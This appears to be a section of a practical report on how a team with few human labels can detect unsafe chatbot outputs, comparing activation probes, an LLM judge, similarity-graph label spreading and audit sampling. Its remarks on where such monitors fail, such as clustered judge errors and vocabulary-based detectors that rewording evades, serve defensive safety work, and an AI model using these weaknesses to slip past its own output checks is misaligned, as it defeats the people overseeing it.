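These figures are for a probe that uses every layer of the model at every token. A simpler probe, which uses one layer at the last token, often does better with few labels. On false statements with a 32-billion-parameter model, it did better than the full probe up to about 9,100 labels. A team with 700 labels should probably start with the simpler probe. It should also try layers about two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through the model, where Wu and Wei found the lowest error on false statements.

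The formulas can also help a team choose between more labels and a larger model. In one example, with 10,000 labels already collected, they predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 with a 14-billion-parameter model. Wu and Wei compare the two options by multiplying parameters by labels, which makes them nearly equal. But for a team that pays reviewers, the smaller model would need 4,900 new labels, or 163 hours of reading, while the larger one could use labels the team already has.

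### What the constructed datasets leave out

The six datasets consist of pairs of texts that are identical except for the words that decide the label. For example, a request about printing passable banknotes at home is paired with one about printing stage money. The test is demanding because a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Ordinary safety data are easier. On 14 public collections that Wu and Wei checked, a classifier that used only words and word pairs reached ranking scores between 70% and 100%. A real pool might therefore need fewer labels than the table suggests, though a detector that depends on vocabulary will also be easier to evade.

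In three of the datasets, the label depends on the request, not on the answer. Every example with a jailbreak or injected text ends with the same refusal, so a reviewer who judged prompt and response together would call all of those outputs safe. The policy dataset includes responses, but both halves of a pair show the same content with different clauses, so the probe never has to separate a dangerous answer from a harmless one to the same question.

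Half of the examples in each dataset are positive, so the results don't show how well the probes work when the positive class is rare. In the running example, a probe that caught half of the unsafe outputs with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag 500 unsafe outputs and 990 safe ones, for a precision of 34%. The main experiments also used base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into chatbots. On false statements, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 gave lower errors at every size, which is reassuring, but Wu and Wei fitted their formula to chat models only on that task and with the simpler probe.

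### Calibrating a model judge

A judge can start without any labels, because the written rule replaces the training examples. To calibrate it, the team runs the judge on the whole pool, and reviewers then read random outputs from each band of scores, as when choosing a cut-off for propagated scores. Disagreements between the reviewers and the judge often reveal a gap in the rule. The team can also put some labelled examples into the judge's prompt. Xia and colleagues cite a system, LLMaAA, that made a model's annotations more reliable this way.

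At 1% prevalence, overall agreement with reviewers is as poor a measure of a judge as accuracy is. Suppose a judge catches 85% of the unsafe outputs in a pool of 100,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It agrees with a perfect reviewer on 97.9% of the pool, but it flags 850 unsafe outputs and 1,980 safe ones, so its precision is only 30% and its kappa is 0.44. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about one safe output in a thousand.

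Published comparisons with people give little reason to assume that level of accuracy. In 2026, Ren and colleagues found frequent errors in a test on companion chats, and Sabadin and colleagues found them in a test on hate speech. Neither test can show how a current large model will perform under a team's own rule, so the team has to measure that on its own outputs, separately for each kind of harm.

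### When a judge's mistakes form clusters

A judge with good average accuracy can still get most of one group of outputs wrong. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (May 2026) found this pattern when language models labelled nodes in five graphs, four of research papers and one of Wikipedia pages. In one collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers about databases, but its accuracy was 81.0% in the easiest cluster of those papers and 21.6% in the hardest. The models labelled papers and pages by subject, not safety, but a safety judge could easily fail in a similar way on one kind of output, such as dangerous instructions written as fiction.

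Spreading a judge's labels over a similarity graph corrects scattered mistakes but makes clustered ones worse. Suppose every output in a cluster is unsafe, and each gets the majority of the judge's labels for 11 neighbours. If the judge is wrong on 20% of outputs at random, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. If the judge is wrong on 78.4%, as in the hardest cluster above, the majority is wrong 98% of the time.

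Thapaliya and colleagues try to detect unreliable regions without human labels. Their method, CANE, calculates the share of an item's labelled neighbours to which the model gave the same label as the item. It averages this share for each label in each cluster and uses the result to estimate reliability. Where the estimate is low, CANE requires higher confidence before it accepts a provisional label.

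The estimate fails when neighbours share a mistake, as the paper acknowledges. In the bad cluster, 78% of the neighbours of an output wrongly labelled "safe" have the same label, so "safe" looks reliable. A correct "unsafe" label looks unreliable because only 22% of its neighbours share it. The method would therefore keep the wrong labels and might overwrite the right ones.

CANE beat the strongest competing method in eight of ten comparisons on its own benchmarks, and in eight of ten again when a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did the labelling. However, its reliability estimate added only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Its correction step made 4,787 changes, of which 56.8% produced the right label and 23.0% replaced a right label with a wrong one.

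Human labels solve the problem more directly. If reviewers label five outputs from the bad cluster, the chance that all five labels match the judge's is about 1 in 2,000. But a judge that is wrong on only 20% of a cluster will pass the same check a third of the time. Reading five outputs in each of 100 clusters takes 500 labels, so the team should concentrate on large clusters and those with the most serious kinds of harm.

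### Combining the judge, the reviewers and the graph

These methods work better together if each does what it is good at. The judge labels everything, reviewers check it where it is most likely to be wrong, and the graph shows which of its errors belong together. In the running example, the team could use its 700 labels like this:

- 250 on outputs where the judge disagrees with a cheap classifier or with the propagated scores
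- 250 on outputs the judge flags, spread over as many clusters as possible
- 200 on random outputs that the judge calls safe, with extra labels in high-risk clusters

For each reviewed output, the team records whether the reviewer agreed with the judge. It then spreads the judge's errors, instead of the safety labels, over the graph, keeping false alarms separate from missed unsafe outputs. A high score means that the judge probably made the same kind of mistake on that output as it did on similar ones.

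Suppose this reveals 400 flagged answers about home security, which the judge treats as advice on burglary. Reviewers read 20 at random and find them all safe. Up to 14% of the group could still be unsafe, so the team shouldn't clear it automatically. Instead, the team can add a ruling and an example to the judge's instructions, run the judge on the group again, and check a few of the outputs still flagged. If all 400 were false alarms and the new ruling removed them, precision would rise from 30% to 35% after about 40 minutes of reading.

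The team keeps the 300 audit labels out of this process. It can combine them with the judge's scores to make a prediction-powered estimate of how many unsafe outputs the pool contains.

If the chatbot will keep producing outputs, the team can then train a classifier or probe on the judge's corrected labels and use it to screen new outputs cheaply. Google trained its small model for detecting offensive pairs of searches and ads in a similar way. The classifier or probe will learn any mistakes that remain in the judge's labels, and its training results can't show them, so reviewers need to keep labelling a random share of new outputs.

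### Choosing by pool and budget

If rows of this table lead to different choices, the row on expected evasion should usually take priority, because a method that works well on ordinary outputs may miss all the outputs that are varied to avoid detection.

| Situation | Best use of most labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of about 1% or less | Search for unsafe examples with the judge, a classifier and the graph before training a filter | Evidence from social-media comments that searching helps; reasoning for the order |
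| Prevalence of 10% or more | Train a classifier or probe, since random labels will include enough unsafe examples | Reasoning |
| Fewer than about 300 labels | Calibrate a judge | Reasoning |
| About 1,000 labels | Check a judge's verdicts, and try a probe if the team can run a large open model | Reasoning for the judge; evidence from constructed pairs for the probe |
| Several thousand labels, many of them unsafe | Train a text classifier | Evidence: 2,000 balanced labels came within about 0.03 F1 of 34,000 on WildGuard responses |
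| Many near duplicates | Label one or a few outputs per group and spread the labels | Evidence from ad images; reasoning for model outputs |
| Few near duplicates | Use a judge, classifier or probe | Reasoning |
| Little evasion expected | Use the cheapest method that passes the team's tests | Reasoning |
| Evasion expected | Use a judge kept out of the chatbot's training, links between accounts, and more random reading | Evidence that rewording changes classifiers' verdicts; reasoning for the remedy |
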